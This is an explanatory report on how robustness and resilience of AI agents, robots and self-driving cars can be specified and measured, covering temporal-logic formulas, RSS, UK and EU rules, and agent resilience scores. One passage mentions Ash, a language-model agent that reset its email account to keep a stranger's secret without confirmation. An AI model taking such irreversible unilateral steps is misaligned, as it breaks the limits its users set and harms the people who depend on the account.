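For the hospital, φ could be "no sample has been waiting for more than twenty minutes", with α at ten minutes and β at one hour. Suppose a sample becomes overdue at 9:00 and the robot catches up at 9:06. Another becomes overdue at 9:07, and from 9:09 everything runs on time. The robot fails R(φ), which requires the first recovery to last an hour, because that recovery lasted one minute. It would pass a looser formula that required only that an hour with no overdue samples begin by 9:10.

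The hospital can cover a whole day by requiring that R(φ) hold at every moment when φ is violated. Chen and colleagues instead put "always" directly in front of R(φ), which is stricter because R(φ) must then also hold while φ is true. At 8:59 φ is true but will not stay true for an hour, so the robot fails the requirement a minute before φ is violated.

Chen and colleagues tried their formula on a simulated drone that delivered packages to two rooftops. Its load made it spiral on the way up, and it repeatedly came closer than 1.5 metres to a building. They set both α and β to four seconds. In the worst episode, the drone took 4.25 seconds to get back to that distance, a quarter of a second too long, and then stayed at least that far away for 9.8 seconds.

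They also simulated a flock of 30 birds and knocked 20 of them off course at random during three 50-second periods. With α and β at 30 seconds, the flock at one point took 72.7 seconds to form a single group again. The simulation was still displacing birds for about the first 20 of those seconds, which the formula does not account for. Chen and colleagues still conclude that the flock is resilient overall, so they did not treat missing their own limit as decisive.

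The resilience formula still applies when every assumption about causes has failed. Because it covers disruptions nobody has described, engineers can seldom prove in advance that an agent will satisfy it, for example that a robot will recover within ten minutes. They can still design for it, and *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) applies the formula to the control of cyber-physical systems. The formula limits how long a violation lasts but not how severe it is. A drone 1.4 metres from a wall and a drone scraping along it are equally in violation, so a hospital would need a separate limit on severity.

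### Guarantees that depend on the partner

Proof becomes easier if the requirement states what the agent may assume about others. Engineers call such a requirement a contract. It guarantees certain behaviour provided that the environment and the partners stay within stated limits. The robot's contract might be that it always delivers within twenty minutes if the lift agent always sends a lift within three minutes of confirming a booking. The robot's maker can check this without knowing how the lift agent works, so the contract covers even lift agents that nobody has written yet, as long as they meet the three-minute limit.

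The weakness is that, in logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. *Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) points out that once the environment breaks the assumption, a system therefore meets such a specification whatever it does. In the fire drill, the lift agent broke the assumption when it confirmed a booking and sent no lift. After that, the robot would have fulfilled its contract even if it had blocked the stairs.

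Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, propose that a small violation of the assumptions should lead to only a small violation of the guarantees. Their logic replaces true and false with five values. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) lists them: a condition can always hold, or it can fail finitely often, infinitely often, almost always or always. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) considers a case in which the assumption fails for a while and then holds forever. The agent may then break its guarantee for a while too, but must eventually keep it permanently.

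In the hospital, this means that if the lift agent fails the robot only a limited number of times, the robot must eventually stop delivering late. This improves on a contract that lapses at the first failure. However, "finitely often" could mean twice or a million times, and "eventually" could mean next year, so a hospital would still want Chen and colleagues' α and β to put times on the recovery.

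### The following-distance rule

The best-known contract for an agent among other agents is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car with others on all sides cannot ensure that none of them hits it, and it can avoid such positions only by staying off the road.

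Each rule has two parts, as the introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains. One is a condition that the car can check from present speeds and distances. The other is a "proper response" that the car must make when the condition fails. For a car behind another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum gap:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B, or zero if this is negative.

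Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes a response time ρ before it brakes, may speed up during that time with an acceleration of up to a, and then brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

1. During the response time the rear car covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 m/s.
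2. It then needs 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop, which makes 39.75 metres in all.
3. The front car stops within 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14.06 metres.
4. The gap must be at least 39.75 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

If the gap shrinks below the minimum, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. They also show that if all road users kept to the rules and the assumptions, there would be no accidents.

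The proof no longer applies if the front car hits an overturned lorry and stops instantly. The front car then covers no distance while stopping, so the rear car needs the full 39.75 metres. The table shows what happens to a rear car that keeps exactly the required 25.7 metres, accelerates as much as the rule allows and brakes no harder than it has to.

| Event | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
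| Front car brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | 25.7 m | No collision |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 17 km/h |
| Rear car's worn brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m | 29 km/h |
| Front car stops dead | 39.75 m | 38 km/h |

In each collision, the rear car obeyed the rule as far as its brakes allowed. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, notes that a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer clear. So the contract can still require evasive action after the assumption fails, but it can no longer guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

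Always leaving 39.75 metres would remove the dependence on the front car's brakes, but the lane would carry fewer cars. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,790 cars an hour with gaps of 25.7 metres and about 1,220 with gaps of 39.75 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that assuming unlimited braking means treating every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the limits, so that everyone knows what drivers may assume about one another. Setting these limits involves the same tradeoff as choosing a worst-case set.

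Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, doubt that any fixed limit will hold on real roads. Most cars cannot brake harder than about 10 m/s², but better tyres, new brakes or even a driver with a strong leg can raise the figure, so a limit that is right most of the time may still fail occasionally. A car's own braking ability is also uncertain, because brakes get wet, hot and worn. A fixed following distance that was safe on an icy hill would be so long on a dry, flat road that few people would want the car.

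Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses, even for two cars on a straight road. The formula compares where the two cars stop, and its proof assumes that the front car brakes harder. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other figures as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the front car slows down first, and the rear car gains almost 1.9 metres on it before their speeds match, so at any smaller gap they collide while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

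Their main proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small domains, such as dry and level or icy and steep, and to prove safety in each with its own limits. This lets the car keep a short gap where that is safe. But the proof then depends on the car recognising which domain it is in, so uncertainty about braking is replaced by uncertainty about the car's perception of the road. Despite these problems, RSS is still widely adopted according to *ScenePilot*, which also describes its caution as desirable for cars in service.

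### Limits that hold whatever the cause

Some outcomes are bad enough that a requirement can rule them out unconditionally. Chen and colleagues' drone must stay below 120 metres, even in gusts or with heavy loads. Similarly, a software agent could be required never to take an irreversible step without confirmation from whoever the step affects. Ash, the language-model agent that reset its email account to protect a stranger's secret, would have broken this requirement. Its designers could have written the requirement without foreseeing the stranger, the secret or the missing tool for deleting emails.

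An agent can always keep a limit on its own actions, if necessary by doing nothing, but it cannot always keep a limit on the state of the world. The hospital robot cannot guarantee that it will "never be within half a metre of a person", since a visitor may walk up to it. A better limit would be that the robot never drives towards a person who is within half a metre. The drone did not fully control its distance from the building either, because its load pushed it over the limit.

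The agent also has to detect that the limit applies. The rule "never move off with a person under the car" would have covered the Cruise collision, whatever had thrown the woman into the taxi's path, but the taxi's software had not recognised that she was there. Engineers could instead base the limit on something the car can detect, for instance "never move off after an impact until someone has established what the car hit". A car following this rule would stop unnecessarily after striking a plastic bag and might block traffic.

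Confirmation also has problems. Ash asked the wrong person, so the limit must specify who can confirm. Waymo's cars asked the right people, who could not answer quickly enough. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. For example, a blood sample may spoil while the hospital robot holding it waits for permission to take an unusual route. The hospital would have to list which steps count as irreversible, and that list can be incomplete too, although it is probably much shorter than a list of situations.

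A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies every outcome limit, so these limits are useful only alongside a requirement that the robot do its job.

### The careful and competent driver

The law expects human drivers to behave reasonably in any situation, including those nobody has listed, and courts decide afterwards whether they did. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this approach to self-driving vehicles by requiring the government to publish safety principles designed to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for assessing human drivers.

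The standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Law Commissions, which advised on the Act, had also considered requiring vehicles to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents to their consultation agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else.

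The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten principles. For instance, a vehicle should keep control during unexpected events, behave in ways that other road users understand, and recognise the limits of its capability. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses nearly the same benchmark.

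This form of requirement has no list of assumptions that could fail, so it covers the overturned lorry and the foil balloons as fully as an ordinary junction. However, it is hard to tell whether a vehicle has met it. The Department for Transport reports that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and that members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised a vehicle.

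Officials in Britain and the Netherlands are trying to describe driving behaviour that an examiner can observe. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches help with ordinary driving, but an examiner can observe only the situations that come up during the assessment.

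People can still use the standard to judge an event clearly afterwards, even if nobody foresaw it. Exponent's comparison of the Cruise taxi with a human driver implies that the taxi met the standard until it hit the woman, but not when it then drove on.

Comparing an agent with a person is less helpful when the agent has no human counterpart. During the San Francisco power cut, each Waymo car that waited for confirmation may have seemed careful enough on its own, but the trouble came from hundreds of them waiting at once. No single driver has ever been in that position. It is also unclear which human a lift agent should resemble.

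RSS began as an attempt to make this kind of standard exact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as an interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A computer can check their version in an instant, but they had to decide in advance how hard a reasonable driver should expect the car ahead to brake, whereas a court can judge that after seeing the accident.

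### Five verdicts on one fire drill

The differences show up when the hospital applies each form of requirement to the fire drill in which the robot waited for a lift among people heading for the stairs.

| Requirement for the robot | Verdict on the drill |
|---|---|
| Keep the largest regret small over a chosen set of situations | None, if the set leaves out drills during visiting hours |
| After any overdue delivery, catch up within ten minutes and stay on time for an hour | Failed, if a delivery stayed overdue for more than ten minutes |
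| Deliver within twenty minutes if the lift agent sends a lift within three minutes of confirming | Met, because the lift agent did not send one |
| Never stop on a route to the stairs while an alarm is sounding | Failed |
| Behave as a careful and competent porter would | Failed, since a porter would have heard the alarm and moved aside |

The most troubling result is that the robot met the contract, because the contract is also the requirement its maker could most easily have proved beforehand. The three requirements the robot failed are harder to guarantee, but they do not depend on anyone having thought of the drill. A hospital could reasonably use a contract for everyday performance and add a time limit on recovery and a few outcome limits for when the contract no longer applies. The hospital could then keep the porter standard for disputes about events that none of the other requirements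 covers.

### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act seems to address this problem directly by requiring high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible", including to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Under Article 15(4), providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

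*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Many agents may fall outside both groups. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a provider of a general-purpose system cannot avoid the duties merely by excluding high-risk uses in a disclaimer if those uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

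Like the "careful and competent driver" standard, "as resilient as possible" doesn't rely on a list of situations that could be incomplete. But it provides no measure, time limit or human benchmark to judge by. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions insufficiently specified. It accepts that a law covering all kinds of AI has to be general and leave the details to technical standards, but says it is very uncertain how detailed those standards will be.

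Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness better suited to agents than the Act's other measures of performance, because accuracy assumes a correct answer and many of an agent's tasks have none. But they argue that the Act treats robustness too narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be remedied by backups and shutdown mechanisms. For systems that keep learning, the Act addresses almost only biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. It largely leaves out agents whose objectives change, agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways, and harm that builds up over long interaction with the world.

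Two of their examples involve no fault in the usual sense. Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to keep margins high, at the customers' expense. Anthropic's Claude lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, partly because people could easily manipulate it. A backup copy of either system would presumably have done the same. A second hospital robot with the same software would not have helped in the fire drill either, because it too would have waited for the lift.

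The Article's wording could be read more broadly. It says only that redundancy *may* achieve robustness, so other means are allowed. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) also mentions "unexpected situations" alongside errors and faults. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves think the duty could extend to failures among several agents. Their criticism is therefore more convincing about the remedies the Article names than about its opening sentence.

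Other parts of the Act only partly fill the gap. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents whose failures appear late. But it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this adequately covers harm from interactions that no provider foresaw. The organisations that use a high-risk system choose its tools, permissions and surroundings, but the Act requires little of them on performance beyond monitoring the system and keeping logs. In the hospital's case, that would leave the robot's maker responsible for resilience to a lift agent that the hospital can replace without asking the maker.

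## How are robustness and resilience measured?

A hospital choosing between two robots needs a resilience score, because the AI Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" gives no way to compare them, and a pass-or-fail limit on recovery time is little help if both pass. Researchers have proposed several scores for AI agents since 2024, but two reasonable scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

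### The share of accuracy an agent keeps

Most scores compare an agent's performance under disturbance with some normal level. For robustness, Stephan Rabanser and his colleagues at Princeton University do this with a single division in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They give an agent a set of tasks under normal conditions, repeat the tasks with a disturbance, and calculate

R = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1).

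Accuracy is the share of tasks the agent gets right. Scores are capped at 1, so an agent that does better under disturbance than without it still scores 1.

Dividing an agent's success rate under disturbance by its normal success rate can make a less successful agent look more robust. If one agent falls from 90% to 72% and another from 50% to 45%, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.9, even though the first still completes more tasks under disturbance. An agent that gets 10% of tasks right with or without disturbance has a perfect score. Comparing failure rates makes the gap between the first two agents look larger, because the first agent's failures nearly triple, from 10% to 28%, while the second's rise only from 50% to 55%.

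Rabanser and colleagues wanted a separate measure to complement accuracy, because a capable agent can still be fragile. That is a fair aim, but the hospital would need both accuracies as well as the ratio.

The cap also biases the score slightly downward. Even if a disturbance has no effect on an agent, its accuracy with and without the disturbance will differ by a few points by chance. The score is capped at 1 when accuracy is higher with the disturbance, but falls below 1 when it is lower. The average over many such tests is therefore a little under 1, and a difference between 0.97 and 0.99 may be due to chance.

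An average over several disturbances may not show how the failures are spread across tasks. *Defining AI Agents* therefore lists both average success and worst-case success, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds under every disturbance. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks in five wordings each and fails 10 of the 50 attempts, so its average success is 80%. If it fails the same two tasks in every wording, its worst-case success is also 80%, and a hospital using the agent can give those tasks to someone else. If it instead fails each task in one wording, its worst-case success is zero, and staff can't know beforehand which requests will go wrong.

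### Fifteen models and two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing their bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

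Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then introduced three kinds of disturbance:

- Tool and login failures, with a probability of 20%.
- Changes to the names and formats of data, such as a different way of writing dates.
- Five rewordings of each instruction, which another model, GPT-4o, had written.

Most models scored close to 1 on failures and changed formats. Either they cope well with these disturbances or the disturbances were too mild, and the researchers say that their tests cover only some of the changes agents face in practice. Scores varied much more between models when requests were reworded, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. The researchers find it counterintuitive that a model can handle a broken tool and then fail because a customer phrased a request differently. The rewording result is probably the most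 important of the three for an agent among people, since nurses, for example, will ask for the same delivery in different words.

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Its overall reliability score averages robustness, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success) and consistency (how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task). Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

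If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores (2p − 1)² for consistency of results. The score falls quickly when results are mixed. Five successes in five attempts give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the results are just as consistent as five successes.

The slow rise in reliability is weaker evidence about robustness than it may seem. Most models already scored near the maximum on handling failures and changed formats, so those scores could hardly improve. The rewording score makes up a third of the robustness score and therefore a ninth of overall reliability. A model that improved from 0.8 to 1 on rewording would gain only about 0.02 overall. Low consistency, which the researchers found in all the models, probably explains more of the gap.

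There are other reasons for caution. The researchers used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and a different set could change the results. Where possible, they also turned off the setting that makes a model's answers vary, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. None of the disturbances replaced a partner or changed a partner's goals, so a high score is little evidence that an agent would cope with a new lift agent.

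### A resilience score for a group

The robustness ratio doesn't account for time, so an agent that loses a fifth of its accuracy for a minute can score the same as one that loses it permanently. Manuela Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues account for time in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. They define cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of disruptions that threaten its members' joint welfare.

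To score one disruption, they record some aspect of the group's welfare over time and compare it with a reference, which is the same quantity in a run without the disruption. Let t be the time before the disruption, f the time from the disruption to the lowest point, and r the time from there to the end of the recovery period. The failure profile F is the group's total performance during the fall, divided by the reference total for the same period. The recovery profile G is the same ratio for the recovery period. The score is

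J = (t + F × f + G × r) / (t + f + r).

Suppose the disruption comes at time 10, the lowest point comes at 14 and recovery ends at 24, with a failure profile of 0.6 and a recovery profile of 0.8.

1. The calm before the disruption lasts 10 and counts in full, so it contributes 10.
2. The fall lasts 4 and contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.
3. The recovery lasts 10 and contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8.
4. The score is (10 + 2.4 + 8) / 24 = 0.85.

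If the same disruption comes at time 100 and the group responds in the same way, the score is 110.4 / 114, or about 0.97. If the calm period before the disruption is excluded, the score is 10.4 / 14, or about 0.74. The score therefore depends heavily on how much of the calm period the researchers include.

Under the formula, every group gets the full score for the calm period whatever it does then, so a group that prepares carefully scores no higher for that period than one that doesn't. This weakens the argument that the period should count because the definition of cooperative resilience includes anticipation and preparation.

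Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues divide each run into windows, one for each disruption, and locate the three times within each window. Short windows would limit how much the calm steps before a disruption raise the score, but the formula does not determine where a window should start. In their experiments with trained agents, a single disruption came at step 250, while the first of several came at step 50. Suppose the first window opens at the start of the run, and a group performs at 70% of its reference for 100 steps after each disruption. The group then scores 0.91 for a disruption at step 250 and 0.80 for one at step 50. Scores drop when there are more disruptions, and some of that drop could come from this difference in timing. Leaving out the calm steps, or including the same number before every disruption, would make the scores easier to compare.

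When there are two disruptions, with scores J₁ and J₂, the researchers combine them as

½ (J₁ + J₂) × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. They repeat the step for further disruptions. The idea is to give more credit to groups that learn from trouble, but it has an odd consequence.

| First disruption | Second disruption | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
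| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

A group that handles both disruptions well scores lower than one that handles the first badly and the second well, so a group could raise its score by handling the first one worse.

The last step combines several aspects of welfare using a harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.75, but their harmonic mean is 0.6. This makes it harder for a group to make up for a very low score on one aspect with high scores on the others.

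### Vanishing apples and greedy bots

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score in a computer game in which agents pick apples from a shared orchard. Apples grow back faster when more are left on the tree, and a tree disappears for good if an agent takes its last apple. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but everyone loses if they all do. They measured apples per agent, trees per agent, how equally the agents shared the apples, and hunger.

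Researchers compared agents trained by trial and error with agents that used the language model GPT-4. In one set of nine scenarios, apples suddenly vanished one, two or three times. Each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing, but at least one always stayed on each tree. In a second set, two bots entered the orchard, picked greedily for a short, medium or long time, and left.

The trained agents generally scored higher when apples vanished, but the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three scenarios with greedy bots. In some of the data, the trained agents picked at the same rate after the bots left as before, while the GPT-4 agents changed pace and moved back towards their usual behaviour. The researchers suggest that the GPT-4 agents may have adapted to what the bots did. Alternatively, they may have slowed down because fewer apples were within reach.

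Scores mostly fell as disruptions became more frequent or severe. But when apples vanished with a probability of 30%, the trained agents scored higher after three disruptions than after two. The researchers attribute this to the credit for improvement and see it as a sign of adaptive capacity. However, they had trained these agents beforehand on ordinary episodes, so it is unclear what the agents could have learned between disruptions. The way the formula combines scores may alone explain the result.

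The two kinds of agent are also hard to compare, because the researchers measured each against its own performance without disruptions. The GPT-4 agents tended to pick the orchard bare, and a group that already does badly without disruptions has less performance to lose when they occur.

### People and GPT-4 agents in the same orchard

The same research group addressed this problem in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (December 2025), which compares groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. Every group faced the nine scenarios with vanishing apples, in order from mildest to most severe, with one greedy bot in the orchard throughout.

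People controlled their characters with a keyboard and saw only the area around them. Those who could communicate sent ten-second voice messages. The GPT-4 agents received written descriptions of their surroundings and could send messages of up to 50 words. After each scenario, they answered 20 questions about what had happened and applied the lessons in the next one.

To make the scores comparable, the researchers used the same reference for everybody. For each aspect of welfare, the reference is the median of four typical values, one for each kind of group. A score of 1 means performance equal to the reference.

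People scored higher than GPT-4 agents across the scenarios, and their scores stayed high as the disruptions got worse. Talking helped them only a little. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply in the harder scenarios without communication. With messages, they did well in several intermediate scenarios but still did badly when many apples vanished several times. The researchers think people left the last apples on a tree, whereas the GPT-4 agents tended to take them.

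Both people and GPT-4 agents mainly used messages to pass on what they saw. They seldom bargained or proposed a joint plan or an agreement, so most of the benefit of communication for the GPT-4 agents probably came from shared information.

People then played a version four times as long (1,000 steps), in which apples grew back more slowly. At the end, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained. With communication, every resilience score was above 0.79. The GPT-4 agents did not take part because they had used up the orchard before step 250 in the shorter game.

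The study is good evidence that these GPT-4 agents managed the orchard worse than people did, but weaker evidence about language models in general. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers tested it with only one design for memory and planning. They suspect that other agents with similar designs have the same limits, but did not test any. The agents also depended on a program to turn the picture of the orchard into words, so some of their trouble may have come from the description. Every group met the scenarios in the same order of increasing difficulty, so people may have kept their scores high partly because they were getting better at the game with practice.

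Using a common reference instead of each group's own normal level changes what the score means. Suppose one group normally keeps six trees and falls to five after a disruption, while another normally keeps three and loses none. The groups score 0.83 and 1 against their own normal levels, but 1.11 and 0.67 against a common reference of 4.5 trees. The common reference shows which group does better in a disrupted orchard, but part of the difference existed before the disruption.

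The 2024 paper is the better source for the score's formula, because the version printed in the 2025 paper does not divide the failure and recovery profiles by the length of each period. In the worked example, the 2025 version would give a group that lost nothing a score of 5.25 instead of 1. The omission is presumably a misprint, since the 2025 paper also says that 1 means no difference from the reference.

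### How long recovery takes

A hospital may care less about a score between 0 and 1 than about how many minutes the robot is out of action. Companies that run computer services have long recorded mean time to recovery (MTTR). *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to groups of language-model agents that are still running but have lost track of their task. It divides each recovery into the time taken to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

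This division shows where the delay arises. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's cars detected at once that a signal was dark, but were then delayed while they waited for confirmation.

To test the measure, Or ran a partly simulated news-search system 200 times. The system treated a poor match between an article and the query as a fault and chose one of four remedies.

| Remedy | Number of runs | Median recovery time |
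|---|---|---|
| Try the tool again | 42 | 4.5 seconds |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.9 seconds |
| Return to an earlier state | 44 | 7.0 seconds |
| Ask a person to approve | 21 | 12.2 seconds |

The program simulated the delays, including the person's, so these times show only that it is possible to collect the measure, not how fast real agents or supervisors would be.

The median recovery time over all runs was 6.21 seconds, and the average time between faults was 6.73 seconds. From these figures, Or calculates 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077 and concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrections. But his own formula for the share of time a system works properly gives 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21), which is about 52%, so the system spent nearly half its time recovering. He correctly describes 0.077 as a lower limit on the share of working time, but when faults are this frequent, the limit is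 far below the true figure.

Or recommends the median because a few very slow recoveries can distort an average. For unanticipated situations, though, those slow recoveries may be the most informative, because they are the most likely to involve something the engineers had not thought of. If the hospital robot takes one minute to recover on nine occasions and four hours on a tenth, its median recovery time is one minute and its mean is nearly 25 minutes.

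The average also leaves out undetected faults. In the Cruise collision, a log that timed faults from detection would have shown no fault until the wheel monitor stopped the taxi.

### What recovery costs

Two agents can finish the same task after a disruption although one of them needs far more work to do it. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) compares ten methods for controlling an agent in simulated homes, using 400 household tasks such as fetching and moving objects. The researchers use three main measures:

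- **Recovery cost** adds up the extra planning, movement, delay and risk between the moment an agent goes off course and the moment it is back on track, relative to the work that remained.
- **Instability** is the largest change in how an agent carries out a task, relative to the size of a change in its instructions or surroundings.
- **Stress capacity** is the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which the agent still performs acceptably.

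The table shows five of the ten methods. Lower is better for recovery cost and instability.

| Method | Tasks completed | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

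Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recoveries took 4.8 times as much effort. In a hospital, this could mean a robot drives back and forth through a busy ward before it finds the right door. No method was best on all three measures.

A low recovery cost does not always indicate good performance. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. The formula requires a moment when the agent gets back on track, so it cannot account for failures in which the agent never does. ReAct's recovery cost may be low partly because the measure leaves out such failures.

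More worryingly, stress capacity can count an agent as acceptable even when it breaks a safety standard. The researchers compare progress, completion, recovery cost, instability and safety violations with minimum standards, so that a ratio below 1 means the agent missed a standard. They then average the lowest few ratios. If the two lowest are 0.7 for safety and 1.4 for progress, the average is 1.05 and the agent counts as acceptable. A separate check on each task uses only the lowest ratio, but stress capacity does not. A hospital would do better to treat safety as a requirement that no other result can offset. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide a rare disaster.

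The researchers also used the measures to find an agent's weaknesses and tried to fix them. When they gave the agent hints for getting back on track, its recovery cost fell from 59 to 34, but the share of work it completed under stress also fell, from 89% to 82%. In another trial, they stopped it from waiting endlessly in difficult situations. Completion under stress rose from 83% to 92%, but recovery cost rose from 37 to 100. Either change would look like a clear success if developers published only the measure they were trying to improve.

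### Two robots, four scores

A buyer who sees a single score cannot tell which disruptions the testers chose, what they counted as normal or whose welfare they included, though each of these choices can determine which robot scores highest.

Suppose the hospital tries two robots. On a normal day, robot A makes 18 of 20 deliveries on time and robot B makes 12. In crowded corridors, A makes 17 and B makes 10. When the lifts fail, A makes 9 and B makes 8. Nurses answer all 20 patient calls on time on a normal day. During the lift failure, they answer 18 with B but only 12 with A, because A keeps asking them for help.

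| What the score compares | Robot A | Robot B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded corridors with each robot's own normal day | 0.94 | 0.83 | A |
| Lift failure with each robot's own normal day | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Lift failure with a common reference of 15 deliveries | 0.60 | 0.53 | A |
| The same, combined with patient calls by a harmonic mean | 0.60 | 0.67 | B |

All of these scores are arithmetically correct, but a manufacturer that can choose freely among them can nearly always find one that favours its product. Publishing the number of deliveries and answered calls for each condition would let the hospital calculate whichever score suits its needs.

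Deciding whose welfare counts is difficult even in the orchard. When people could talk to each other, the apples were shared slightly less equally. The researchers think this happened because the players were keeping the greedy bot away from the trees. The equality measure seems to have included the bot, so protecting the orchard lowered the score. Leaving the bot out would be easy to justify, because it is only a program written to cause trouble. The hospital could not leave out a visitor who blocks the robot's way, because his safety counts however much he delays the deliveries.

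## How can agents be tested in situations their designers did not think of?

Any score for robustness or resilience depends on which disturbances the designers of the test chose. They can still test situations they did not think of by leaving some details open. They can list the conditions and let a program combine them, or set up a building and let trained partners, a search program or real people decide what happens in it. Leaving more details open allows a test to uncover more kinds of surprise, but it also makes the test harder to repeat and makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the test caused a failure.

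### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any chosen number of factors at least once. This small example has three yes-or-no factors and covers every combination of values for each pair.

| Test | Wet floor | Fire drill | Low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

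Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover every pair of conditions. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight. None of the four tests has all three conditions at once, so they would miss a failure that needs a wet floor, a drill and a low battery together.

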